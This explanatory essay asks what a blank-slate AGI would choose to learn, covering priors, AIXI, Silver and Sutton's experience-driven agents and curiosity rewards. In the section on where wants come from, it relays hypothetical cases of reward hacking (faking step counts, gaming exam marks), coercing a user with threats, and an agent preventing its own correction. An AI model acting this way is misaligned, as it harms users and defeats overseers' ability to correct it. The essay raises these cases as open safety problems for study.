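# What a machine mind without human knowledge would choose to learn, and whether its motives would resemble ours

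## What does it mean for a mind to start without human knowledge?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to learn and reason across about as wide a range of subjects as a human can. Most discussion of AGI assumes that people will train it on human knowledge from books, code and conversation. Suppose instead that engineers switch on an AGI that has no human knowledge: no language, no arithmetic, no physics and no list of the questions people find interesting. It can learn all of these, but nobody tells it where to begin.

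A machine that starts without human knowledge might study selectively, since its time is finite and it has to leave most subjects alone, at least for a while. It might also draw its own conclusions. It lacks human knowledge only at the start, so it could work out a physics for itself, or later read ours and disagree with it. Or it might decline to learn, either by turning down one subject or by giving up learning altogether.

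To decline to learn something, a mind must have been able to learn it and must have had some reason or drive not to. A rock doesn't decline to learn, because it can't learn. Selective study also involves a motive, since choosing to study tides over beetles is different from coming across tides first. Asking what a mind would choose to learn therefore means asking about its motives, and in particular about curiosity, a drive to find things out for their own sake. Humans plainly have this drive, but philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a general intelligence would have to.

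### What is blank about a blank slate

"Blank slate" is the usual name for a mind that starts without learned knowledge. Such a mind may still have built-in assumptions or wants, but people who argue about blank slates often fail to distinguish among the three.

Knowledge is what a mind has learned, such as that cups fall when you let go of them or that Paris is in France. The mind in this hypothetical starts without it.

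Built-in assumptions are harder to see. Before it has any evidence, a learner has to treat some possibilities as more likely than others, and the probabilities it gives them are called its prior. Suppose two people watch a stranger's coin come up heads five times in a row. Beforehand, one thought the chance that the coin had two heads was about 1 in 1,000, and the other thought it was 1 in 2. A fair coin gives five heads one time in 32, so this result is 32 times as likely with a two-headed coin. The first person is now about 3% sure that the coin has two heads and the second about 97% sure, although both saw the same tosses and reasoned correctly. Two machines with no knowledge at all could also start with different priors and so draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

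A machine's wants are separate from its memory and its prior. Two machines could start with the same empty memory and the same prior, but one might want a full battery and the other might want to predict what happens next. The first would start by looking for a socket, while the second might well sit and watch the rain.

A mind can lack knowledge and still have wants and expectations. A newborn baby has learned almost nothing, but it wants milk and warmth from the first hour and seems to have some expectations about faces and voices. A mind that lacked all three probably could not learn.

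### Agents, rewards and goals

A few terms from AI research make it easier to discuss a machine's wants without assuming that it has feelings. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that senses a table leg and steers around it. A reward is a number the agent receives, which its builders have designed or trained it to increase. For the vacuum cleaner, it could be the grams of dust collected in an hour.

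Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring more reward. A dog that gets a biscuit whenever it sits learns to sit in much the same way, without anyone explaining how.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to reach another goal. Someone who loves music wants to hear a concert for its own sake, and wants a ticket only to get in. If the orchestra played in the street, she would no longer want the ticket. This distinction matters for curiosity because a machine can investigate the world tirelessly for instrumental reasons without being curious.

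A reward and a final goal may differ. An owner gives a dog biscuits to teach it to sit, but the dog might come to care about the biscuits, the owner's attention, or the kitchen.

### Four earlier blank minds

Philosophers imagined such a mind long before computers existed. In the twelfth century, the Andalusian physician and philosopher Ibn Tufayl wrote *Hayy ibn Yaqzan*, about a boy raised by a doe on an island with no other people. When the doe dies, Hayy cuts her open to find the part that has failed, hoping to mend it, and decides that whatever animated her has left her heart. He goes on to study fire, plants, animals and the motions of the heavens, and by middle age he has reasoned his way to a single necessary cause of the world. Then a visitor arrives from a nearby inhabited island, whose religion has an inner meaning that agrees with Hayy's conclusions.

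Hayy starts without anyone else's knowledge, but he does have wants. He first studies anatomy to try to save a life, so his investigation is instrumental and begins with love. Ibn Tufayl also decided what Hayy would find, and had him arrive at Ibn Tufayl's own philosophy. The story is therefore evidence about its author, and can't show whether independent minds converge.

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke famously asked his readers to suppose the mind to be "white paper, void of all characters". He argued that all its knowledge comes from experience, through the senses and through the mind's observation of its own workings. He still took for granted powers such as remembering and comparing, and he accepted that nature gives us a desire for happiness and an aversion to misery, though he is often quoted as if he thought we begin with nothing. He counted that desire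 and aversion as inclinations of the appetite rather than innate knowledge, so a mind could have them before it knew anything.

The French philosopher Étienne Bonnot de Condillac tried to derive attention, memory, comparison, judgement and desire from sensation alone, without Locke's ready-made powers. His *Treatise on the Sensations* (1754) describes a marble statue with the inner organisation of a human being but no ideas, whose senses he opens one at a time, beginning with smell. When it smells a rose, the statue is, as far as it can tell, the smell of a rose. Its mind develops because some smells are pleasant and others are not. The statue attends to smells that please or hurt, so it remembers them, and it can then compare them with the present one and want the better one back. Without pleasure and pain, he thought, sensations would pass over the statue without leaving a trace, and after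 many years it would know no more than at the first instant.

Condillac had only introspection to support this strong claim. The claim is also the clearest early statement of an idea that AI researchers later built into machines, that a blank mind can't start learning until something makes one experience matter more than another.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed writing a program that imitates a child's mind and then educating it, rather than writing one that imitates an adult's. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped there would be so little mechanism that it would be easy to program. He left open whether to make the child machine as simple as possible or to build in a complete system of logical inference. Part of the teaching would use reward and punishment signals. The machine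 would tend to repeat whatever came shortly before a reward and avoid whatever came shortly before a punishment, a method recognisable today as reinforcement learning.

But Turing's child machine is taught. He guessed that its education would take about as much work as a human child's, with the purpose of filling the blank sheets with what adults know. A child machine without a teacher or syllabus would be close to the hypothetical AGI.

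### Why the question is now practical

Today's language models cannot show what a mind without human knowledge would choose to learn, or whether its motives would resemble ours, because they are first trained on an enormous amount of human text. A model that asks questions or takes up a subject unprompted may only be imitating people who did so in that text. Later reinforcement learning does not remove this problem, because it starts from a model that already has human concepts and traces of human motives.

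Some researchers, including David Silver and Richard Sutton, want to build systems that depend far less on that text. Silver led the work at Google DeepMind on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go, and on AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can reproduce a great deal of human competence, but that imitation alone probably won't exceed it in many of the subjects that matter, since a theorem nobody has proved is not in the data. They add that the stock of human writing good enough to improve a strong system is running out. They conclude that agents need a source of data that gets better as they do, and that their own interactions with the world provide one.

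Silver and Sutton describe four changes. Agents would have one long stream of experience instead of short conversations. They would act through sensors, instruments and software as well as through chat. They would plan by predicting how their actions will affect the world, and might come to reason in some medium other than human language, since Silver and Sutton think human language is very unlikely to be the best one available. Their rewards would come from the consequences of their actions.

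A cake recipe illustrates that last change. At present, an expert typically judges the machine's recipe by reading it. What the paper calls a grounded reward would come from someone who has eaten the cake. The difference matters because a system rewarded by the expert's opinion can't benefit from a recipe that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton think the world is full of usable signals of this sort, including profit, exam results, energy consumption and hunger. They also mention the hypothesis that pursuing a single such signal well enough in a rich enough environment might produce broad intelligence, because even a simple goal can require many skills.

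The agents Silver and Sutton describe would still start with some human knowledge. The paper's leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working against software that checks proofs. The human proofs were only about a thousandth of the total, but they came first, and people also supplied the formal language and the rules for what counts as a proof. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that experience and human data are not opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and much of its experience is of people. They also propose that a user's stated goal, such as "improve my fitness", should determine which signals make up the reward, so the agent would not choose its own wants.

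Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one trained on thought from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. Getting past each stage took experiments, and a system with no access to the world would be limited to what its teachers believed. This is a good argument for letting a machine test the knowledge it inherits, but a much weaker one for giving it none, because the people who moved physics beyond Newton had studied his work. A machine that starts from nothing also has to wait for the results of its experiments. Silver and Sutton observe that trials of a new drug cannot finish overnight, however clever the designer, and they say this could limit how fast such systems improve.

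Silver has since left DeepMind to act on the argument. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every way that matters. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he says he wants one that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed round to date, and that by September it had hired six senior people, four of them Silver's former DeepMind colleagues.

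The company has funding but no public results. *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as having no product when it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing in June. It has no papers, benchmarks or demonstrations either, according to FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, a forecaster's post from some time after that month. The forecaster's median date for a first public result is February 2028, with an 80% range from early 2027 to mid-2030, and the forecaster thinks the most likely setting is a game or some other simulated environment. This is an outsider's estimate based on very little evidence.

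So far, the intended machine exists only as a description. Huang and Lin describe it in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, though their account is hardly neutral, since they are partners in Sequoia, one of the company's investors. They call the machine a "superlearner" and say that it will have no pre-training and nobody to imitate, and that it will discover everything, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, through the consequences of its own actions. If Silver's team manages that, the superlearner will begin with about as little human knowledge as the AGI in the hypothetical. But people will still influence what it wants, because in reinforcement learning, as Kahn explains, the person who trains the model sets the reward. Huang and Lin also say that the superlearner will learn in a world "built to teach it". People will have decided what that world contains, so if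 the machine one day takes up number theory, the reason may be that its builders put some there.

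## Can a mind learn with no built-in assumptions and no wants?

The builders of such a machine might try to keep their own influence out of it entirely by giving it no expectations about its world and no wants. But it couldn't learn anything from what it saw without expectations, and without wants it would have no reason to look at one thing instead of another.

### Learning from four bits

Suppose a machine watches a lamp that is either on (1) or off (0) at each of four moments. There are sixteen possible sequences. A designer who wanted to avoid prejudice might have the machine treat all sixteen as equally likely. If the machine then sees 1, 1, 1, only 1110 and 1111 remain possible, and they are still equally likely. So the machine gives the lamp a 50% chance of being on at the fourth moment, the same as before it saw anything.

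More evidence doesn't help. If all million-bit sequences are equally likely, a machine that has seen 999,999 ones in a row still gives the last bit a 50% chance of being a one.

This prior is a very strong opinion, even though it looks like the most open-minded one available, because it amounts to certainty that every bit is a separate toss of a fair coin. Someone who had no idea how the lamp worked would allow that it might tend to be on. Suppose a second machine thinks the lamp has some fixed chance of being on at each moment, and treats every chance from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Before any evidence, it gives 1111 a probability of 1/5 and 1110 a probability of 1/20, so after seeing 1, 1, 1 it expects another 1 with 80% probability. A third machine, built to expect ons and offs to even out, would predict a 0, with arithmetic as correct as that of the other two.

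David Hume described the underlying problem in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). We expect bread to nourish us tomorrow because it has nourished us in the past, but neither logic nor experience justifies that expectation. There is no contradiction in the course of nature changing, and any argument from past to future already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Hume concluded that we make this inference out of custom, and he thought nature had made it an instinct. His account of how people learn therefore includes a built-in assumption.

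In the 1990s David Wolpert, partly with William Macready, proved a set of results known as the no-free-lunch theorems. Roughly, if you average over every possible world and give each the same weight, all learning methods do equally well on cases they haven't seen. You can check this with the four bits. Suppose one machine always predicts that the fourth bit will match the third, and another always predicts that it won't. Each is right on eight of the sixteen sequences.

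These theorems show that any advantage one learner has over another depends on a match between the learner and its world. They don't prove that no learner is better than any other, or that general intelligence is impossible, as people sometimes claim, because nearly all of the worlds they average over are noise. Of all the million-bit sequences, fewer than one in a thousand have a description at least eleven bits shorter than the sequence itself. Our world has regular patterns, such as cups falling every time we let go of them, so a machine that expects patterns to continue will beat one that expects them to break. The theorems leave open how detailed the match has to be. A general preference for simple patterns might be enough, or a mind might need to start out expecting solid objects.

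The study of infants leads to the same requirement. The developmental psychologists Spelke and Kinzler point out that any learning mechanism needs some unlearned ability to detect and analyse its inputs and draw inferences from them. They note that a child who hears French could logically end up speaking Swahili. No child does, and since the French sentences alone don't rule it out, the reason must lie partly in how children learn.

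### AIXI, an ideal blank slate

The closest thing to a formal model of a blank-slate agent is AIXI, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) presents as a theory of ideal reward-seeking behaviour. AIXI assumes nothing about its environment except that it is computable, meaning that some computer program, perhaps with an element of chance, could generate everything that happens to the agent.

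At each step AIXI acts, and then receives an observation and a reward. To choose an action, it considers every program that could be running its world and discards those that don't reproduce its history so far. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. It then works out how much total reward each possible plan would bring on average across those programs, allowing for the fact that it can change course as it learns, and takes the first step of the best plan. In symbols:

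$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\left(r_k+\cdots+r_m\right)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards, *k* is the present step and *m* is the last step of the agent's life. *U* is a general-purpose computer, and *q* is a program for it, of length ℓ(*q*). The sum on the right is the total weight of all programs that would output those observations and rewards given those actions. The alternating maxima and sums represent the agent picking its best action at each future step and averaging over what the world might do in response.

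Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. In the lamp example, a program that prints ones forever is very short, but one that prints ones and then switches to zeros has to specify when to switch. For a typical point in a million-bit sequence, that takes about 20 more bits, so the program gets roughly a millionth of the weight. After several hundred thousand ones, AIXI would therefore assign a high probability to the next bit being a 1, which the first machine never could.

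No computer can run AIXI, which Hutter calls its major drawback. He also describes the model as free of adjustable parameters, and says there are strong arguments that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. "Unbiased" is hard to defend, because the length of a program depends on the language you write it in. For any particular world, you can design a language in which that world takes a thousand extra bits to describe. If the agent only has to predict, enough evidence will eventually make up for a bad choice of language. But AIXI also acts, which affects what evidence it gets.

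In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Hutter, Leike (2016) proved that an unlucky or malicious choice of prior makes AIXI misbehave drastically. Some of these priors stop it from exploring at all. Leike concluded that Hutter and Shane Legg's measure of intelligence, which is built on the same foundations, is "entirely subjective".

The dependence is easier to see in how Kim and Lee (2026) define the ideal agent AIXI in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. They start with a collection of possible environments, give each one a prior weight that someone has to choose, and define AIXI as the policy that does best in the weighted mixture. They also describe a new ideal agent, AIQI, which directly predicts how much reward each action will bring instead of modelling its world. AIQI still needs a prior, this time over ways of predicting reward, and their proof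 that it eventually comes close to the best possible behaviour assumes that the prior gives some weight to the correct predictor.

The reward comes from outside too. Hutter splits each input into an ordinary observation and a reward because, he writes, humans will eventually be the agent's environment and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". AIXI is a theory of how to pursue a given goal when you know almost nothing.

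### Why an indifferent mind has nothing to choose

Now suppose nobody gives the machine a goal, so it values every outcome equally. In decision theory, an action's score is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the machine values every outcome at 5, then reading about tides, reading about beetles and doing nothing all score 5. Studying can't break the tie, because new evidence changes the probabilities but the weighted average is still 5.

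The machine might still act. Hutter mentions in a footnote that when several policies tie for best, we might take the first in a fixed alphabetical order. Under that rule, an AIXI with constant rewards would follow the first policy on the list. AIQI can break ties at random, so it might pick a book that way. If the AIXI spent years reading about beetles, swapping the codes for the two books would have made it read about tides instead. Someone who watched it and concluded that it was interested in beetles would be mistaken.

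An indifferent machine could still learn. AIXI updates its weights after every observation, whether or not it receives a reward, so an indifferent AIXI facing a window would become very good at predicting what happens in the street. This counts against Condillac's claim that sensations leave no trace without pleasure and pain. Language models in pre-training are a practical example. They learn to predict text that other people have chosen, and the process doesn't require them to prefer one outcome to another. Condillac's idea holds up better as a claim about selective study, because a mind without wants can learn from whatever it observes but has no reason to look at one thing rather than another.

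I don't think a mind that wanted nothing would study even to find out whether anything is worth wanting, because a mind moved by that reason would already want to do what is worthwhile.

Learning facts about the world doesn't seem to give a mind wants either. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) gives the example of seeing a man in a queue and learning that people who stand there get ice cream after a few minutes. This gives you a reason to join the queue only if you already like ice cream. Hume is the best-known defender of the view behind this example, that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act, though some philosophers reject it.

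### Where wants could come from

The most direct method is for programmers to write a reward. Silver and Sutton propose a version of this in which a user's stated goal determines the reward. A neural network would combine measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken into the reward, and the user's feedback would correct the network over time.

Byrnes argues that this plan would fail. An agent rewarded for a user's step count could strap the step tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for the user's fitness could threaten to kill him unless he exercised. Programmers usually deal with this by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects that to work until an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it.

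He also thinks that an agent can come to want something other than its reward. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would produce a large reward in the brain. The agent plans using what it has learned to value, and the reward comes only after it acts.

Neither Silver nor Sutton seems to have answered Byrnes publicly. Their paper partly answers him by proposing that user feedback can correct a reward that has gone wrong, but Byrnes expects a capable agent to get around this kind of correction. One reader of his post suggests that developers may have to solve most reward hacking before they can build extremely capable systems. That might be true, but it's a hope about how the technology will develop and doesn't tell anyone what reward to write. Byrnes admits that he has no good plan and claims that nobody else does either.

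His criticism is about safety, but it also applies to what a machine would study. If its builders rewarded it for high marks in physics, it might learn physics, or it might study the people who set the exam to find out how to get high marks.

In a 2022 series of essays on brain-like AGI, Byrnes divides the human brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up most of the brain's volume, starts life with no useful content and has to learn everything. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits and supplies the rewards that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. On this account, a newborn has innate wants but almost no innate knowledge. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the cortex's content is innate, but an engineer could build a machine with the same division without settling that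 question.

A few general drives can produce quite specific interests, such as an interest in trains, without any gene specifying them. In the comments on his 2025 post, Byrnes imagines two eight-year-olds, one who has just read about trains and one who has just read about dinosaurs. Trains and dinosaurs are big, loud and slightly scary, which he thinks sets off a drive to play. Each boy then wants to talk about his subject, because amazing a friend satisfies a drive to feel liked. A blank machine with different drives could read about both subjects and find neither worth mentioning.

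The philosopher Aaron Sloman thinks wants don't have to involve reward. In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009), he proposed that a mind could have something like reflexes that produce motives instead of movements. One might respond to a half-open box by adding "see what's inside" to the mind's current list of things to do. The mind doesn't have to expect or get any benefit from looking. Evolution could have kept such reflexes because ancestors who had them picked up useful knowledge, even though the individual doesn't know that.

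Almost any consistent behaviour can be described as maximising some reward. Sloman's machine, for example, could be said to receive a reward of 1 whenever it completes an item on its list. But this description doesn't show that the machine contains such a number or learns by trying to increase it. A machine that did learn from reward should gradually stop opening boxes if they were always empty, while Sloman's could go on opening them forever. Even so, Sloman's machine has wants only because its design includes the reflexes, so it isn't a counterexample to the argument about indifference.

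### How much to build in

A mind that chooses what to learn therefore needs at least a prior and a source of wants. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought it should have much more. In *The Well-Designed Child* (1997), he argued that what a child learns depends on the mental structure it is born with, and that evolution has fitted this structure to the world. For example, objects continue to exist when nobody is looking at them, and children very probably assume this from the start when they interpret what they see.

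In slides for a 2007 talk, McCarthy bet that a blank slate would need a long time to infer that three-dimensional objects exist, and said he didn't think any AI system could do it. His evidence that babies have a head start came from an experiment that Elizabeth Spelke repeated in 1993 with two-month-olds. The babies watched an object go behind a screen, and then a second object came out the other side, timed as if the first had hit it. Once the babies were bored, the experimenters took the screen away. In one version the first object hit the second, and in the other it stopped short but the second moved off anyway. The babies looked longer at the version without a collision, while babies who hadn't first seen the events with the screen looked equally at both.

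McCarthy concluded from an experiment with two-month-olds that babies have innate expectations about how objects move. But by that age babies have already spent many hours watching things move, so the experiment doesn't rule out that they learned these expectations.

McCarthy wanted a robot child to start with a similar set of abilities, such as telling appearance from reality, recognising the parts of an object and working backwards from a goal to the steps that would achieve it. He thought attempts to build an artificial baby had always failed because the baby started with only its sensations. Simon Sparks (2001), then a student, objected in a commentary on the paper that McCarthy had left out the ability to want things, which Sparks thought makes a child interact with the world in the first place.

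Sutton is the best-known advocate of building in very little. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he reviewed seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built in their knowledge of the subject, which helped for a while, but general methods of search and learning that could use more computing power eventually did better. He concluded that designers should build in the means of making discoveries, not the discoveries themselves. Such a system would still have a lot built in, since a method of search or learning has its own assumptions, and reinforcement learning needs a reward.

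Evidence since McCarthy's talk favours Sutton, at least about objects. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta reported that a network trained to fill in missing parts of ordinary videos could often tell possible events from impossible ones, including cases where an object vanished behind something, though nobody had given it the concept of an object. But it learned from a lot of video, all filmed by people who chose where to point the camera, so the result doesn't show that a machine starting alone would learn about objects quickly.

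McCarthy's approach also has a problem specific to this thought experiment. If engineers build in assumptions about solid objects, natural kinds, and cause and effect, they put human knowledge back into the machine, and its later choices become weaker evidence about what a mind without that knowledge would do. Simulated evolution might produce similar assumptions without engineers writing them in, but somebody would still have to decide which simulated creatures survive.

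One item on McCarthy's list, focused curiosity, is hard to leave out of even a very sparse design. In a passage that Sparks quotes, he explained why he wanted the robot child to have it, using the saw marks on the boards of his office wall as an example. A machine that simply wanted information would have no reason to stop studying those marks, because in the technical sense, which measures only how unpredictable something is, their pattern contains as much information as the answer to what is for lunch or the results of research on artificial intelligence.

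## What would a mind rewarded for learning choose to study?

McCarthy's saw marks example shows that "it wants information" is too vague a specification for a machine. Since the early 1990s, researchers have proposed several exact specifications. Each is a form of intrinsic motivation, a drive to do something, such as learn or gain control, for its own sake rather than for an outside reward. Anyone building a curious machine has to pick one, and that choice largely determines what the machine will study.

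### A library with four subjects

Suppose the machine spends a week in a library with four desks and must stay at the desk it picks. Each desk has a large stack of cards. The machine predicts what a card will show, then turns it over, and gets through 500 cards in the week. Its error on a card is its surprise, measured in bits. If it gave the right answer a probability of 1/8, the error is 3 bits, because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2. If it was certain and right, the error is zero.

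The abacus desk has ten beads, each either up or down, and cards with questions about what happens when you move a bead. The machine mastered these questions long ago. At the lottery desk, each card shows a new, fair draw from 64 numbers, so the machine's error will stay at 6 bits.

The vocabulary desk has 10,000 words of a foreign language. Each card shows a word and sixteen pictures, and the machine has to predict which picture goes with the word. Learning one word doesn't help it predict any other, so in a week it learns 500 words, 5% of the total, and its average error across the whole vocabulary falls only from 4.0 bits to 3.8. The machine learns much faster at the tide desk, where it has to predict at which of eight times high water will come. One formula out of about a million candidates gives all the answers, and the machine can find it from a few dozen cards.

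| Desk | Error per card before | Error per card after a week | Bits learned about the world | Results the machine can choose between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus (mastered) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,024 |
| Lottery (pure noise) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vocabulary (slow) | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2,000 | 4 |
| Tides (fast) | 3.0 | 0 | 20 | 2 |

The vocabulary yields 2,000 bits because each of the 500 words provides four bits. The tides yield only 20 because 20 yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one formula out of a million. The last column counts what the machine can bring about on purpose. It can set the abacus to any of 1,024 patterns, give the librarian one of four orders in the foreign language, and open or shut a sluice gate in a model harbour at the tide desk. It can't influence the lottery.

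### Prediction error

The simplest rule rewards the machine for being surprised. In the version that Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, the reward at each step is

$$r_t=-\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1})\mid x_t,a_t\big)$$

Here *x* is what the agent observes, *a* is its action, φ is a compressed description of the observation, and *p* is the probability the agent's model assigned to what came next. The less likely the result was under the model, the larger the reward. As the model improves, familiar places yield less reward, so the agent moves on to unfamiliar ones.

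Under this rule, the machine in the library goes to the lottery desk and stays there. It learns nothing all week, yet it collects more reward than it could at any other desk.

In many environments the rule works far better than that. Burda and colleagues ran agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, with surprise as the only reward. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal what the designers wanted. In Breakout, for example, where the player keeps a ball in the air to knock out bricks, an agent that gets a point for every moment it stays alive will score well without any curiosity.

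The agents still learned to play. With one choice of φ, they beat a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and with another, in 70%. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies grew long enough to break the emulator. Most of the agents avoided dying, even though death carried no penalty, because it sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

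But people designed those games to keep players interested. A player who gets further in Mario sees new things, so an agent that seeks surprise also tends to succeed. Burda and colleagues offer this explanation, and they report that in a few games, such as Ice Hockey, the curious agents could do worse than random play. A blank machine in a desert or an ocean would not have this help, because nobody designed those places to keep it interested.

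The lottery desk is a version of what researchers call the noisy-television problem. If a television shows random images, an agent that seeks surprise may watch it forever, since even a perfect model can't predict the next image. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem emerged soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber first used prediction error as a reward in 1991.

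Burda and colleagues tested how a television would affect a curious agent. They put the agent in a virtual maze of nine rooms, with a single reward in the room furthest from where it started. Without curiosity, the agent never found the reward. With curiosity, it typically learned to reach the reward every time. When they added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents did eventually reach the reward consistently.

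One of their choices of φ kept mainly the features of the scene that the agent's own actions affect. That should filter out leaves blowing in the wind, but it doesn't filter out a television that the agent controls with a remote.

A subject that is too hard for the machine, or that the machine can see only part of, can trap it just as true randomness does, because the surprises never stop. Encrypted messages are as unpredictable as lottery draws to a machine that can't do the mathematics to decrypt them.

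### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's own remedy, also from 1991, was to reward the fall in error instead of the error. In its simplest form:

$$LP_t=\bar e_{t-\tau}-\bar e_t$$

The bars denote the machine's average error over a stretch of recent experience, and τ is how far back it looks for the comparison. Over the week, the error falls by 3.0 bits at the tide desk and 0.2 at the vocabulary desk, and does not change at the other two. The machine therefore studies tides until it has mastered them, then turns to vocabulary, which now offers the fastest progress.

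Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) built this rule into robots in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*. Their system groups the situations a robot has encountered, trains a separate predictor for each group, and tracks which predictors are improving. The robot usually does whatever it expects will improve its predictions fastest, and sometimes acts at random.

The first test was a simulation in which a wheeled robot could move around a room and make sounds. It had to predict how far away a toy would be. A sound in the lowest third of the pitch range made the toy move at random, one in the middle third made it stop, and one in the top third made it jump to the robot. The robot concentrated first on the high sounds, whose effect was easiest to predict, and then on the middle ones, where it also had to work out how its own wheels changed the distance. It largely avoided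 the low sounds.

In the physical test, which *The Playground Experiment* also describes, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues put a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat with toys. It could turn its head, bat at things and bite. Its behaviour developed in an order nobody had programmed. After a period of disorganised movement, it practised one kind of movement at a time without much regard for the toys. Later it began biting the toy it could bite and hitting the one it could hit.

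In a related experiment, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) asked in *Discovering communication* whether a robot could come to communicate without any drive to do so. Its surroundings included ordinary objects and another robot that responded to sounds. The learning robot explored the objects first, then took up vocal exchanges because by then it could learn most from them. This suggests that a machine could take an interest in others without any built-in social motive. But the researchers had supplied a voice, a small set of movements, and a partner that answered, so the robot had few activities to choose from.

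One weakness of learning progress as a reward is that the machine needs time to measure it. Suppose it checks every day, after about 71 cards, by counting its wrong guesses. At the vocabulary desk, the error rate falls by about 0.7 percentage points a day. At the lottery, where it guesses right one time in 64, luck alone typically changes the rate by about two points from one day to the next. On a lucky day, the lottery will look like the better subject. Comparing error rates over a longer period would correct this, but the machine would then take longer to leave desks where it can't learn anything.

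A machine that follows recent progress would also give up on subjects where improvement takes a long time to begin. Someone learning to read music may play no better for months and then improve quickly, but the machine would have quit by then. A forgetful machine could even earn the same reward twice, by forgetting what it learned about the tides and learning it again.

These difficulties help explain why the problem is still open after more than thirty years. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes robust exploration around noisy televisions as unsolved, and notes that methods that eventually learn to ignore noise can waste many samples on it first. It proposes another form of learning progress as a solution. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) considers a different fix, a modified curiosity reward that would not hold an agent in front of a screen that switches among a few preset images, but could hold it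 there forever if the screen kept showing new ones.

### Agents that seek knowledge

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes a mathematical model of an ideal agent that needs no teacher and whose only goal is to explore its world completely. Like AIXI, the agent keeps a weighted list of possible worlds, but its reward comes from what it observes, not from a number that someone else supplies.

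Orseau's agent comes in an entropy-seeking form and a later information-seeking form. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) set them side by side in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*:

$$u_{\text{entropy}}=-\log_2\xi(e)\qquad\qquad u_{\text{info}}=H(w_{\text{before}})-H(w_{\text{after}})$$

In the first formula, *e* is the new observation and ξ(*e*) is the probability the agent gave it, averaged over all the worlds on its list. An entropy-seeking agent therefore wants observations it thinks unlikely. In the second, *w* is the agent's probabilities over possible worlds and *H* is their entropy, or uncertainty. The difference in entropy is the information gain, which is how much the observation changes the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in.

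The two quantities are closely related. On average,

$$\mathbb{E}[u_{\text{info}}]=H(\xi)-\sum_{\nu}w_\nu H(\nu)$$

The first term on the right is the total surprise the agent expects. The second is the surprise that would remain if someone told it which world, ν, it was in. For a lottery card, both terms are 6 bits, so the information gain is zero. For a new vocabulary card, the first is 4 bits and the second is zero, so the agent gains 4 bits. If every possible world were deterministic, the second term would always be zero and the two agents would want the same things.

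Over the week, the lottery offers an entropy-seeking machine 3,000 bits of expected surprise, compared with 2,000 from the vocabulary and 20 from the tides, so it chooses the lottery, as the surprise-seeking machine does. An information-seeking machine chooses the vocabulary.

Information gain favors the vocabulary desk, even though the machine's predictions improve much faster at the tide desk. It measures how much of the present error comes from ignorance instead of chance, while learning progress measures how quickly the error is falling. The machine has a great deal to learn at the vocabulary desk, one word at a time, but only 20 bits to learn at the tide desk.

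If the machine had 21 weeks and could change desks, it would learn both the vocabulary and the tides under either rule, in one order or the other. The difference between the rules matters when there isn't time to learn everything, as would be the case outside a library.

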